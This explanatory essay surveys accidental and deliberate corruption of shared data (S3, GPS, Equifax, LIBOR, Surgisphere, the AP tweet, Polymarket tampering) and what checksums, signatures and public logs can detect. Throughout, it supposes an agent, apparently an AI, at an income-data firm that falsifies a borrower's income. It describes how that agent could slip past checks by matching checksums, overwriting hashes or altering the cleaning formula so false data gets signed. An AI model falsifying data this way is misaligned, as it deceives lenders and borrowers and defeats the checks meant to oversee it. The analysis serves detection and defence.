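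According to Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*, any outage longer than 7.44 hours in July entitled a customer to a 25% credit, but customers had to request it by e-mail. One customer concluded that the company would need "two 'S3s.'" Amazon added checksums to the status messages so that servers could reject corrupted ones. It also reduced the amount of gossip, set alarms on it, and made a full restart much faster.

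A month earlier, a faulty load balancer (a machine that distributes incoming requests among servers) had intermittently corrupted data in S3 for about 36 hours over a weekend, according to *Amazon S3 Issues* (Miller, 2008). Customers who used checksums to verify their files saw the problem. Amazon then promised to watch for unusual error rates on requests that carried checksums, Data Center Knowledge reported. A customer who had sent a file without a checksum could have stored a damaged copy without any warning.

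### GPS time, January 2016

Telecom companies, power grids and broadcasters use the time supplied by GPS satellites to synchronize their equipment. The satellites run on GPS time, which has counted seconds without leap seconds since January 1980. UTC, the official world time, occasionally adds a leap second to keep in step with the Earth's rotation. Each satellite therefore broadcasts a correction that receivers use to convert GPS time to UTC. In January 2016 this correction was 17 seconds, give or take about two nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

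Late on January 25, some GPS satellites began broadcasting a correction that was wrong by 13.0 or 13.7 microseconds, depending on how a receiver did the calculation. The published tolerance is 0.12 microseconds. The bad data also carried a reference date in May 2014, although a new correction should have a reference date about 70 hours in the future. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, is the official technical account.

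The US Air Force, which ran GPS, blamed its ground software and said the problem arose when it removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation (statement in RNT Foundation, *GPS Anomaly*, 2016).

Navigation was unaffected, because receivers calculate positions in GPS time and do not need the correction. Users who needed precise UTC had trouble. A BBC story, *GPS error caused '12 hours of problems' for companies* (2016), reported that several telecom clients of Chronos, a time-monitoring company, had 12 hours of system errors, and that others had blamed GPS for disturbances to BBC radio. Dagle (2016) told power-grid engineers in *An update on recent GPS timing issues* that some clocks had had problems. According to GPS World, the military had received no reports of trouble with GPS-aided munitions.

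Operators normally send each satellite new data about once a day, so the error went out one satellite at a time and reached 15 of the 30 over eight hours. Under the GPS specification, a correction is valid for about six days around its reference date. Receivers that checked the date discarded the bad data, but many that did not check it gave the wrong time to the equipment they served.

The operators learned of the error from users, who complained through the Coast Guard and the GPS Operations Center. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 12:49 a.m. Mountain time, more than eight hours after the first bad broadcast and about three minutes after the fifteenth satellite began transmitting bad data. The operators then stopped all uploads and looked for the cause. After finding it, they sent correct data to all 15 satellites in roughly an hour and a half, eight times the usual pace. The last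 bad broadcast ended 13 hours and 45 minutes after the first began.

GPS met its published standard for UTC accuracy even for receivers that used the bad data. That standard allows the error to exceed 40 nanoseconds 5% of the time, and operators usually assess it over 30 days. GPS could therefore exceed the limit for up to 36 hours a month and still comply, which makes the standard a poor way to detect an error that lasts half a day. A separate integrity standard covers large errors that come without a timely warning, and GPS may have violated it for these receivers.

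Kovach and colleagues recommended checking data before upload, better monitoring, and clearer guidance for receiver manufacturers. They also proposed that receivers choose the correction with the latest reference date within the next 72 hours. This rule would have kept the error within two nanoseconds during the week of the incident. But they noted that the rule would not catch a correction with a reasonable date and wrong values.

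### Equifax's credit scores, spring 2022

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores for lenders. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live system. Credit scores depend heavily on dates. Values that might have been wrong included the number of credit inquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

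Scoring formulas such as FICO's received wrong inputs, although the formulas still worked as designed and Equifax's underlying credit records were unchanged. Equifax also sold some of these inputs separately, so scores that other companies calculated themselves may have been wrong too.

Published figures for the number of people affected range from 139,000 to about 4 million, mainly because they count different things. The lawsuit that followed covers about 4 million people. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting* (2026), by Gibbs Mura, one of the law firms representing them, describes their scores as lowered. However, the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes anyone for whom Equifax reported a score or input that differed at all from the correct one. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* cites a report that scores shifted by more than 20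 points in either direction, so some went up.

Using Equifax's own analysis, the regulator found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The two 25-point figures are compatible if Equifax also counted increases, which the regulator's figures exclude.

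Most errors were small. An industry source told National Mortgage Professional that about 12% of the mortgage scores from the affected server were wrong. Fewer than 9% of all the scores were off by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20.

The inaccurate scores went to lenders of every size. Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, named JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally among them, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. A U.S. Senate letter (2022) from Elizabeth Warren and two other lawmakers described a big bank that had received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, off by an average of 8 points.

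Equifax began investigating on March 22, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). It partly fixed the problem on April 6 and fully fixed it on April 8, so it kept sending out wrong scores for more than two weeks after the investigation began. Lenders first heard about the error around May 20, and in late May Equifax was not notifying consumers. It issued its public statement on August 2, the day the *Journal* published its story.

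After correcting the code, which was the easy part, Equifax had to recalculate the scores it had sold and compare them with the originals. Lenders had to work out which loans they would have priced differently. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers for correcting their rates, and dozens did so, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Some lenders reportedly let rejected applicants apply again, but interest rates had risen by then.

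Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 in 2024 over an error that had lowered the scores of about 51,000 residents seeking credit, and agreed to review relevant code before putting it into use. In January 2025 it agreed to pay New York $725,000. The same month, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) imposed a $15 million penalty, though its order also covers Equifax's handling of consumer disputes (CFPB, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). In August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, while denying that it had broken the law (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026). The settlement comes to $25 per affected person before legal fees, but only those who file claims will receive a share. A judge gave preliminary approval on August 17, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists the final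 hearing for January 22, 2027.

The regulator described a second coding error from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's credit files. Equifax fixed the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While cleaning up, it found 10,000 more duplicates, some of which may have dated back to the start of 2020.

### What decides whether anyone notices

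| | S3, 2008 | GPS, 2016 | Equifax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the error | One bit per message | About 13 microseconds | 10 points or less |
| Reach | Every S3 data center | 15 of 30 satellites | About 4 million people |
| When the operator knew | As soon as requests failed | After about 8 hours | Within 5 days |
| When the wrong data stopped | Within 2½ hours of the first alarm | After about 14 hours | After 22 days |
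| When customers knew | As soon as requests failed | Within hours | After about 9 weeks |

*For Equifax, "customers" means lenders, and the typical size refers to mortgage scores that changed.*

Amazon noticed its error quickly, even though only one bit was wrong, because the error stopped S3. If the bad messages had only made a few healthy servers look slower than they were, S3 might have run on false information for a long time. The GPS error set off warnings in telecom equipment that depends on precise timing. The incorrect credit scores caused no malfunction, because a lender's software accepts 690 as a valid score even when the correct score is 700.

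A second data source helps if someone compares it with the first. Kovach and colleagues checked points one degree apart across the globe at 30-second intervals and confirmed that every user on Earth could receive correct data from at least one satellite throughout the GPS incident. Many receivers used the bad data anyway. Chronos Technology (2016) could see the difference by comparing GPS with eLoran, a separate ground-based radio system. The second source also has to be independent. Tandem's backup programs ran on their own machines but got their data from the failing program.

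Mortgage lenders that take the middle of three bureaus' scores had some protection from Equifax's error, but a car lender that bought only the Equifax score would have received the full error. Even a lender with all three scores might not have suspected a mistake, because the bureaus' scores for the same person often differ by more than 10 points.

It also matters whether the people harmed can see the data. S3's customers could see their requests failing, and telecom engineers could see their systems' warnings. Borrowers who checked their Equifax reports would have found nothing wrong, because the error arose only when the server calculated a score. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* advised them to contact their lender, but until May the lenders did not know either. Dozens of New Yorkers had paid Equifax to see their scores during those weeks, but they had no correct score to compare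 them with. Errors can also last in data that people can see. Consumers can read their own credit files, but some of the duplicate debts may have stayed there for two years.

Such an error can be hard for a lender to spot in its averages. At the big bank in the lawmakers' letter, 18% of applicants had wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points. Even if every wrong score had been too low, the bank's average would have fallen by only 0.18 × 8, or about 1.4 points. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 90 points, the average for 10,000 applicants has a standard error of 90/√10,000, or 0.9 points, so a fall of 1.4 could easily be chance. For a bureau that sells a million scores, the standard error is 0.09 points, and the same fall would stand out. The shared processor can therefore detect a small error much more easily than its customers can, and they depend on its monitoring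 as well as its data.

All three accidents are also cases that somebody eventually caught, so they probably make errors look easier to find than they are.

These errors show that one fault at a shared processor can reach millions of people or half the satellites in a network, but nobody chose who would be affected or how. At Equifax, the effect on a borrower depended on how the dates in their file compared with the date fixed in the code. Most of the wrong scores probably changed no decision. The regulator estimated that thousands of people may have received worse terms, out of more than 600,000 whose scores fell by at least 10 points. If "thousands" means about 6,000, about 1% of that group was affected. Someone trying to change a larger share of decisions deliberately would have to know which applicants were close to a lender's cutoff and push their scores in the right direction without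 alerting the bureau.

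## Cases in which people falsified shared data

For years in the 2000s, interest-rate traders at the British bank Barclays asked colleagues to help move a shared benchmark interest rate. On any day, the traders could work out how much their desk would gain or lose if the rate moved by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, published it every working day for ten currencies and fifteen lengths of loan. Mortgages, business loans and derivatives (here, contracts whose payments depend on an interest rate) referred to it. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the official inquiry, put the total value of these loans and derivatives at $300 trillion or more. EURIBOR was a similar rate for the euro.

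The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator of the time fined Barclays £59.5 million, explains how the rates were calculated. For the dollar rate, sixteen banks each submitted the rate at which they thought they could borrow just before 11 a.m. in London. Thomson Reuters checked the figures for gross errors, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the other eight.

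Suppose the sixteen submissions run from 5.30% to 5.45% in steps of one basis point. The middle eight run from 5.34% to 5.41%, and LIBOR is their average, 5.375%. If the bank that honestly estimates 5.41% submits 5.30%, the four lowest figures become 5.30, 5.30, 5.31 and 5.32. The middle eight then run from 5.33% to 5.40%, and LIBOR is 5.365%. The false submission is eleven basis points too low, but it lowers LIBOR by only one. A submission of 2% would have had the same effect, because the false figure is excluded from the average either way. LIBOR falls because another bank's honest 5.33% replaces the 5.41% in the middle eight. This is why two Barclays traders said they hoped that the calculation would exclude the bank's own figure.

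Smaller lies also moved the average. If the bank at 5.38% submits 5.37%, the average falls by an eighth of a basis point. On March 13, 2006, a Barclays employee who submitted the bank's rates told a trader that the bank would submit 4.90%, although the right figure was 4.91%. Another trader had said that about $80 billion of the desk's contracts depended on that day's three-month rate. On that amount, a full basis point is worth $2 million over three months, and an eighth of one is worth $250,000. A household with a $400,000 mortgage tied to LIBOR would have saved $5 if the same shift had lasted a year.

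The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR, 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR, made by at least 14 traders between 2005 and 2009. The adjustments it documented were mostly between half a basis point and two basis points. It compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request and 14% went against it, though some of the matches must be due to chance.

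EURIBOR was harder to move. At least 40 banks contributed, and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest 15% of submissions. With 40 banks, that left 28 to average, so one bank changing its figure by a basis point would move the average by only 1/28 of a basis point. A Barclays trader therefore spent months recruiting traders at other banks for March 19, 2007, when many futures contracts took their settlement price from the rate. "The trick is you must not do this alone," he wrote afterward. A hedge fund trader warned him the same day that Barclays' low figure was attracting attention.

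In September 2007, as the financial crisis began, Barclays started to lower its LIBOR submissions for another reason, which was to avoid looking as if it was in trouble. A high figure suggested that a bank was, and anyone with a market data service could see each bank's figure. Managers told the submitters not to stand out from other banks. On November 29, 2007, one submitter saw dollar loans offered at 5.60% and wanted to submit 5.50%, but after a conference call Barclays submitted 5.30%.

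Even so, Barclays' three-month dollar figure was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time between September 2007 and the end of 2008, so trimming would usually have excluded it anyway. But Barclays' staff believed that the other banks were also submitting figures that were too low, and trimming can't correct for that. If all sixteen banks lower their figures by ten basis points, the average also falls by ten. One submitter estimated that November that the true cost of money was 5 to 15 basis points above the published rates.

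Outsiders were fairly quick to notice the errors in LIBOR during the financial crisis. The *Wall Street Journal* reported doubts about the rate on April 16, 2008, about seven months after Barclays began lowering its figures. Barclays had told regulators that other banks' submissions looked low, but had not been frank about its own. The bankers' association reviewed the process that summer and kept it. Regulators in several countries began investigating in 2009.

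The traders' requests became public only in June 2012, seven years after they began, and the evidence was largely e-mails and instant messages. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found at the same time that Barclays had attempted manipulation and made false reports, sometimes daily, over four years. The scheme would probably have been very hard to detect from the rates alone, because the changes were small. In one typical instance, Barclays lowered its figure by half a basis point for a single day.

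### Whether the submissions were false

British court decisions have since made it less clear whether "falsified" is the right word. Prosecutors won nine convictions over LIBOR and EURIBOR, and juries acquitted 11 other people, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). The UK Supreme Court threw out the convictions of Tom Hayes, formerly of the Swiss bank UBS, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

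The court reasoned that each submission was an opinion. On most days a bank could truthfully have given any of several rates, so a figure was false only if the submitter did not believe it. Hayes admitted asking submitters to choose a number from that range that suited his trades. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, any regard for trading advantage made a submission dishonest, but this was a question of fact for the jury to decide. The justices added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes.

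On October 7, 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions because of the same misdirection and other legal errors, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026). Two days later, it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, as Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*. Only one of the nine convictions remains.

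Hayes's defense resembles the case of the agent that proposed a twenty-four-month average for Ana's income, where only the motive was objectionable. Some of the Barclays messages show more than a bad motive, since a submitter who enters 4.90% and says it should be 4.91% has not given an honest opinion. Without that message, nobody could have told whether the rate was dishonest or a defensible figure chosen for a bad motive.

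### Repairing and then replacing the rate

The Wheatley Review decided against replacing LIBOR, because so many contracts named it that a quick switch could have caused financial instability and lawsuits. People had stopped trusting the rate after the scandal, but they still had to make payments based on it, and the Review saw no noticeable decline in its use.

HM Treasury's review recommended that banks support each LIBOR submission with records of real transactions. It also recommended that a new administrator replace the bankers' association and look for suspicious figures, and that LIBOR end for currencies and loan lengths with too little trading to check submissions against. The UK government endorsed every recommendation and moved to make manipulation of the rate a crime. The European Union later passed its Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and covers both the firms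 that publish benchmarks and those that contribute data.

One of the review's recommendations was to wait three months before publishing each bank's submissions, so that a weak bank would have less reason to disguise its borrowing costs. But a delay makes it harder for outsiders to spot odd figures promptly.

Regulators eventually abandoned LIBOR because banks no longer lent to one another enough to support it. It had gone out of use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). The main dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, which total well over $1 trillion a day. Anyone who wants to move it has to lend or borrow a great deal at a bad price, whereas a bank could submit a false LIBOR figure at no cost and without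 making a trade.

People can also mislead others through real transactions. Barclays traders sometimes encouraged colleagues to bid for cash at rates that other banks might notice when preparing their EURIBOR submissions. The new rates make such manipulation much more expensive, but people can still trade to influence the published number.

### Surgisphere

Surgisphere, a small company in Illinois, offered medical researchers a product similar to the income firm's. It said it collected patient records from hundreds of hospitals and put them into one standard database. On May 1, 2020, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study based on the database's records of 8,910 Covid-19 patients, which found no sign that common blood-pressure drugs made the disease deadlier. On May 22, *The Lancet* published a second study, of 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals. It reported that patients who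 took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were then trying against Covid-19, were about a third more likely to die, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

The World Health Organization announced on May 25 that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its large international trial. Other trials stopped enrolling patients, and France withdrew permission to prescribe the drug for Covid-19 outside trials.

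These decision-makers, the journals' reviewers and Surgisphere's academic co-authors had not seen the database. But outsiders could compare the published totals with other sources. The *Lancet* paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by April 21, when the country's official total was 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly listed an Asian hospital as Australian. *The Guardian* then contacted seven hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney that would have had to take part for the patient numbers to be correct, and all seven denied involvement.

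On May 28 more than 100 researchers published an open letter listing further problems, including patients who were suspiciously similar across continents. The co-authors asked for an independent audit, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full data, citing its agreements with hospitals. The World Health Organization resumed its trial on June 3. The next day both journals retracted the papers, and three of the *Lancet* authors wrote that they could no longer vouch for the data.

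The *Lancet* paper was retracted after 13 days and the earlier one after 34. Both used the same database, and nothing suggests that the earlier paper was of better quality. It reported what most cardiologists expected, so few people had a reason to look closely until the *Lancet* paper's alarming result drew attention to the database.

Nobody has conclusively proved that Surgisphere invented its records, because nobody independent has seen them. The company's founder defended the data, and it is unclear what the company stood to gain beyond prominence. On June 5, a large British randomized trial reported that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, so the pause probably deprived few people of a useful drug, but if the drug had worked, people would have died because of it.

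### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. They had taken over the account shortly after AP staff received a deceptive e-mail designed to steal their passwords. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

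The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 145 points, or 1%, within roughly two minutes. S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion in market value. Trading programs that scan headlines probably sped up the fall. Prices had recovered almost completely by about 1:13 p.m.

Stock prices recovered quickly because the claim was easy to check. Dozens of reporters were at the White House and could hear that nothing had exploded. AP's own news service, which many trading firms paid for, carried no such story. AP staff said on their own accounts that hackers were responsible, and the president's press secretary said that Obama was fine. Once traders knew the claim was false, they had no reason to value American companies 1% lower.

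Trades made near the bottom stood after prices recovered, so the buyers gained at the sellers' expense. No one has shown that the hackers made money from this. They may have mainly wanted publicity, and they got a lot of it.

### Two bets in 2025 and 2026

People who falsify data to win a bet may need the data to stay false for only a few minutes. Polymarket, a website where users bet on future events, often uses a public data source to decide who won. In one case, users bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. According to Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15?*, the answer would be yes if any part of a certain intersection appeared in red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. The answer would stay yes even if Russia later lost control.

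Polymarket users wagered $1.3 million on the question, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025). Shortly before the bet closed, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Responsible Statecraft reported that Polymarket paid the winners and that the advance had disappeared from the map by the next morning. ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began, and apologized to users, but did not mention betting. ISW dated the edit to the night of November 15 to 16 in US Eastern time. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that it was in place by 10:48 UTC on November 15, more than half a day earlier.

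The second case required no access to a database. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris recorded sharp, brief rises in temperature, DL News reported. The evening readings were higher than the daytime ones. Polymarket users were betting on the day's temperature in Paris as measured at that station, and total betting on each date was more than double the usual amount, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The winnings came to about $34,000.

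France's weather service, Météo-France, examined the instrument and its data and filed a complaint for tampering. NPR (2026) compared the readings with those of another sensor in Paris, which showed no such spike, and reported that local meteorologists had ruled out natural causes. Internet users suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but in late April the method was unknown and the police were still investigating. If someone did heat the sensor, it correctly measured air that was warmer than the air in Paris, and every computer downstream handled its readings correctly.

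People also used both sources for more serious purposes than gambling. Journalists and analysts follow the front line on ISW's map, and The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* notes that the airport's sensors are critical to aviation. A person who wants to win a small bet may therefore corrupt data that many others use, without caring how this affects them.

### Which false data lasted longest

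| | Size of the change | Time until public doubt | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR, traders' requests | Half a basis point to two | About 7 years | E-mails and messages |
| LIBOR, crisis submissions | 5 to 15 basis points, by one estimate | About 7 months | Market conditions that did not fit the rate |
| Surgisphere, *Lancet* paper | Deaths up by about a third | 6 days | Comparison with official counts |
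| AP tweet | Explosions at the White House | Minutes | People at the scene |
| ISW map | One intersection | Within days | Users who were watching that spot |
| Paris sensor | Brief spikes | Under 3 weeks | Physical inspection and comparison with a second sensor |

*The crisis estimate is a Barclays submitter's, from November 2007.*

The table seems to support the view that small, plausible changes last longest. The two kinds of LIBOR submission are the most useful comparison, because they involved the same bank and the same rate. The larger distortion attracted suspicion about ten times as fast. Of the two Surgisphere papers, the one with the unsurprising result also stood for longer. But both differences could have other causes. The financial crisis drew attention to LIBOR, and hydroxychloroquine, the subject of the other Surgisphere paper, was already politically controversial.

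The map is a partial counterexample. The change affected only one intersection on a front line hundreds of miles long, and a Russian advance there was entirely plausible, but people had bet money on that exact spot and noticed immediately. A small change seems to be safe from detection only if nobody who cares about it can learn the truth another way. LIBOR met that condition unusually well, because there was often no single correct figure to compare a submission with, and many of the people best placed to object worked for banks that were also making submissions.

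The cases also differ in how precisely anyone could control the effect. The LIBOR traders and, if the suspicions are right, the gamblers each wanted a particular result and knew in advance what it would pay, because a contract or betting rule calculated the payout directly from the number, without human judgment. But the LIBOR traders could move the average only a little, and other banks' figures could cancel out the change. The AP tweet and the Surgisphere papers had larger effects, but these depended on how thousands of people would react, and there is little sign that anybody planned them in detail.

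As with the accidents, these cases are subject to a selection effect, because they include only falsifications that someone discovered. Suppose people falsify shared data 100 times. Half of the cases are crude, and someone discovers each within a week. The other half are subtle, and each has a 10% chance of discovery in any year. After five years, the public record contains all 50 crude cases but only about 20 of the subtle ones, so about 70% of known falsifications are crude. The subtle cases on record lasted less than three years on average, although the true average for all subtle cases, including those still undiscovered, is ten years.

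The known cases also cannot show how common careful falsification is, because the record could look the same whether 30 cases or 3,000 remain undiscovered. Failed attempts are mostly missing too, since an incident rarely becomes news if, for example, a bank's software rejects a false figure before anyone uses it. The record may therefore make falsification look easier than it is.

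## What checksums, signatures and provenance records can and cannot show

When a Barclays employee submitted 4.90% instead of 4.91%, the computers downstream processed the figure exactly as it arrived. Engineers have good tools for confirming that data have not changed in transit. The weakest detect a failing disk, and the strongest can reveal that a company has rewritten its own past records. None of them would have detected the Barclays employee's change, because the figure was already wrong when it was submitted.

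### Checksums and hashes

A computer stores a checksum with the data, and if recalculating it later gives a different value, something has changed. A very simple checksum for Ana's monthly income is the remainder after dividing it by 97. For $5,700 the remainder is 74. If a failing disk flips one bit and turns 5,700 into 5,188, the remainder becomes 47, and the lender's software rejects the record. About one random error in 97 would go undetected, so real systems use longer checksums. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion.

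A checksum protects much less against deliberate tampering. Anyone who can change the table can usually change the checksum too, so an agent that enters $5,300 can replace 74 with 62. Even if the agent can't change the checksum, it can look for a false income that produces the same one. $5,312 also leaves a remainder of 74 when divided by 97, and at that income Ana's mortgage would take 42.2% of her pay, so the lender would refuse her.

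Cryptographic hashes prevent the second trick. A hash is a longer checksum, often of 256 bits, designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same value in any practical amount of time. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an agent that can overwrite the stored hash can replace it with one that matches the altered data. The income firm could guard against this by sending each night's hash to its lenders separately. An agent that edited the stored table a week later could not change the copies in 200 lenders' mailboxes.

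Accidental corruption alone is common enough to justify checksums, which Amazon had left off its servers' status messages in 2008. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), the first large study of silent corruption on disks, followed 1.53 million disks in Network Appliance storage systems for 41 months from January 2004. It recorded about 400,000 cases in which a block of data no longer matched its checksum. These occurred on only 3,855 disks, representing 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the more expensive "enterprise" ones. The worst 1% of the affected disks produced more than half of the errors. One storage system had 92 corrupt disks, far too many for coincidence, and the cause was probably a component that the disks shared.

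A checksum is useful only when a system reads the data and compares it against the checksum. Network Appliance's systems regularly scanned their disks to do this, and the scans found 49% of the mismatches on nearline disks and 73% on enterprise disks. Without the scans, many errors might have stayed hidden until a second failure destroyed the copy needed for repairs.

On another 365 disks, the checksum matched but the block was the wrong one. This can happen when a disk reports saving new data but hasn't, which leaves the old block in place with its old, valid checksum. If that happened after Ana's staffing agency closed, her lender would keep receiving $5,700 and the checksum would match every time. Network Appliance caught such errors because each block also carried a label showing which file it belonged to and where in that file.

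### Mistakes made before the checksum

A checksum can reveal only changes made to data after the checksum was calculated. Some processors produce wrong results without crashing or giving any warning, which programmers usually assume doesn't happen. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centers can do this. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and they regard these as lower bounds. At a rate of one in 1,000, a firm with 500 processors has about a 39% chance of owning at least one defective processor.

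That rate counts defective chips, not wrong answers, as a blog post from SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, pointed out. Mitra and colleagues report that in tests on two platforms, chips already known to be bad had a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days of continuous testing. Ordinary programs might set off the faults more or less often.

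Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes database rows that went missing because of a faulty processor, and warns that such problems can take months to resolve. The processor had returned 0 for a simple calculation, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. If a processor returned 0 for Ana's hospital pay, her record would show only the $500 a month from her weekend shifts. The income firm would then calculate a valid checksum for $500, and every later check would pass.

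Repeating a calculation helps detect faults, sometimes even on the same chip. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary programs to run many instructions twice and compare the answers, then tried them on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be faulty. They detected 100 defective servers, and the comparisons caught 39% more of them than checks on the same programs' final outputs did. The method works because a faulty chip can give two different answers to the same instruction with the same inputs, depending on what it has just been doing. That also makes the faults hard to reproduce, and only one of the servers they analyzed failed a single-instruction test.

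Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, have similar faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective ones from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Error correction in memory did not help because the errors were in the arithmetic. Only a quarter of the cases were found before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared about a year afterward. An income firm that has a language model read its pay slips would depend on hardware like this.

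### Signatures

To make digital signatures, the income firm creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It signs Ana's record with the secret key, and her lender uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data. If someone changes $5,700 to $5,300 on the way to the lender, the check fails, and the attacker cannot make a valid new signature without the secret key. The check would also catch a change made by an administrator at the company that hosts the firm's files, provided the secret key is stored elsewhere.

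But anyone who can get the firm to sign something false can defeat the check. Firms often have a program sign the whole nightly file after cleaning and matching, and rarely have a person sign each record. An agent that alters the cleaning formula can therefore get false data signed without the signing key.

Old signatures also stay valid, so if a host delivers Ana's February record in May, it still passes the signature check. The lender can catch this only if the firm signs the date together with the income and the lender's software checks the date.

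Signatures are of little use if nobody can verify them. When staff at the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python code, reviewed the signatures that developers had uploaded over the years, they found that neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of them (PyPI, 2024). As a replacement, PyPI introduced signed statements called attestations, which link a file to the source code and the automated process that produced it. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail.

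### Hash trees and public logs

A signature does not stop the firm from changing its own past records. Suppose that in June it replaces Ana's March record with one that lists $5,300 and signs the new version. Both versions have valid signatures, and a lender that downloads only the new one has no reason to suspect a change.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the firm commit to a whole table with one short value. With eight applicants, the firm hashes each record. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values, and repeats this to get two and finally one, the root. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that Ana's record is in the table, the firm gives her lender the record and three hashes: those of the record paired with hers, the neighboring pair, and the other half of the table. The lender can recalculate the root from these. The number of hashes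 grows with the logarithm of the table's size, so for a million applicants the lender needs only 20.

An append-only log applies the same idea over time. Each night the firm adds records and publishes the new root. A lender that saved March's root can ask for a short proof that June's log still contains everything in March's, in the same order. If the firm has rewritten Ana's record, it cannot produce that proof. The firm can still correct a mistake by adding a new entry, but the original stays in the log, where anyone with access can find it.

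This works only if readers compare roots with one another, because a dishonest firm could keep one log for Ana's lender and another for its auditor. Publishing the root where everyone checks it makes this much harder. The incomes can stay private, but the firm has to mix a random value into each record before hashing it. Otherwise the lender of Ana's neighbor in the tree, which receives Ana's hash as part of a proof, could hash every plausible income until one matched.

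Such public logs are already in everyday use. Chrome and Safari generally require public websites' certificates to appear in one. On npm, the main library of JavaScript code, the page for a package with a provenance record links to a log entry, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. PyPI also puts its attestations in a public log, partly to protect users if someone breaks into PyPI itself.

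| What happens to Ana's $5,700 | Checksum kept with the record | Signature | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disk fault turns it into $5,188 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An intruder without the key enters $5,300 and a new checksum | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The firm rewrites and re-signs the March record in June | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A processor miscalculates it before the firm adds a checksum | Passes | Passes | Passes |
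| An agent changes the cleaning formula, and the firm signs $5,300 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

*"Fails" means that the check exposes the change, as long as someone carries it out.*

### Provenance records

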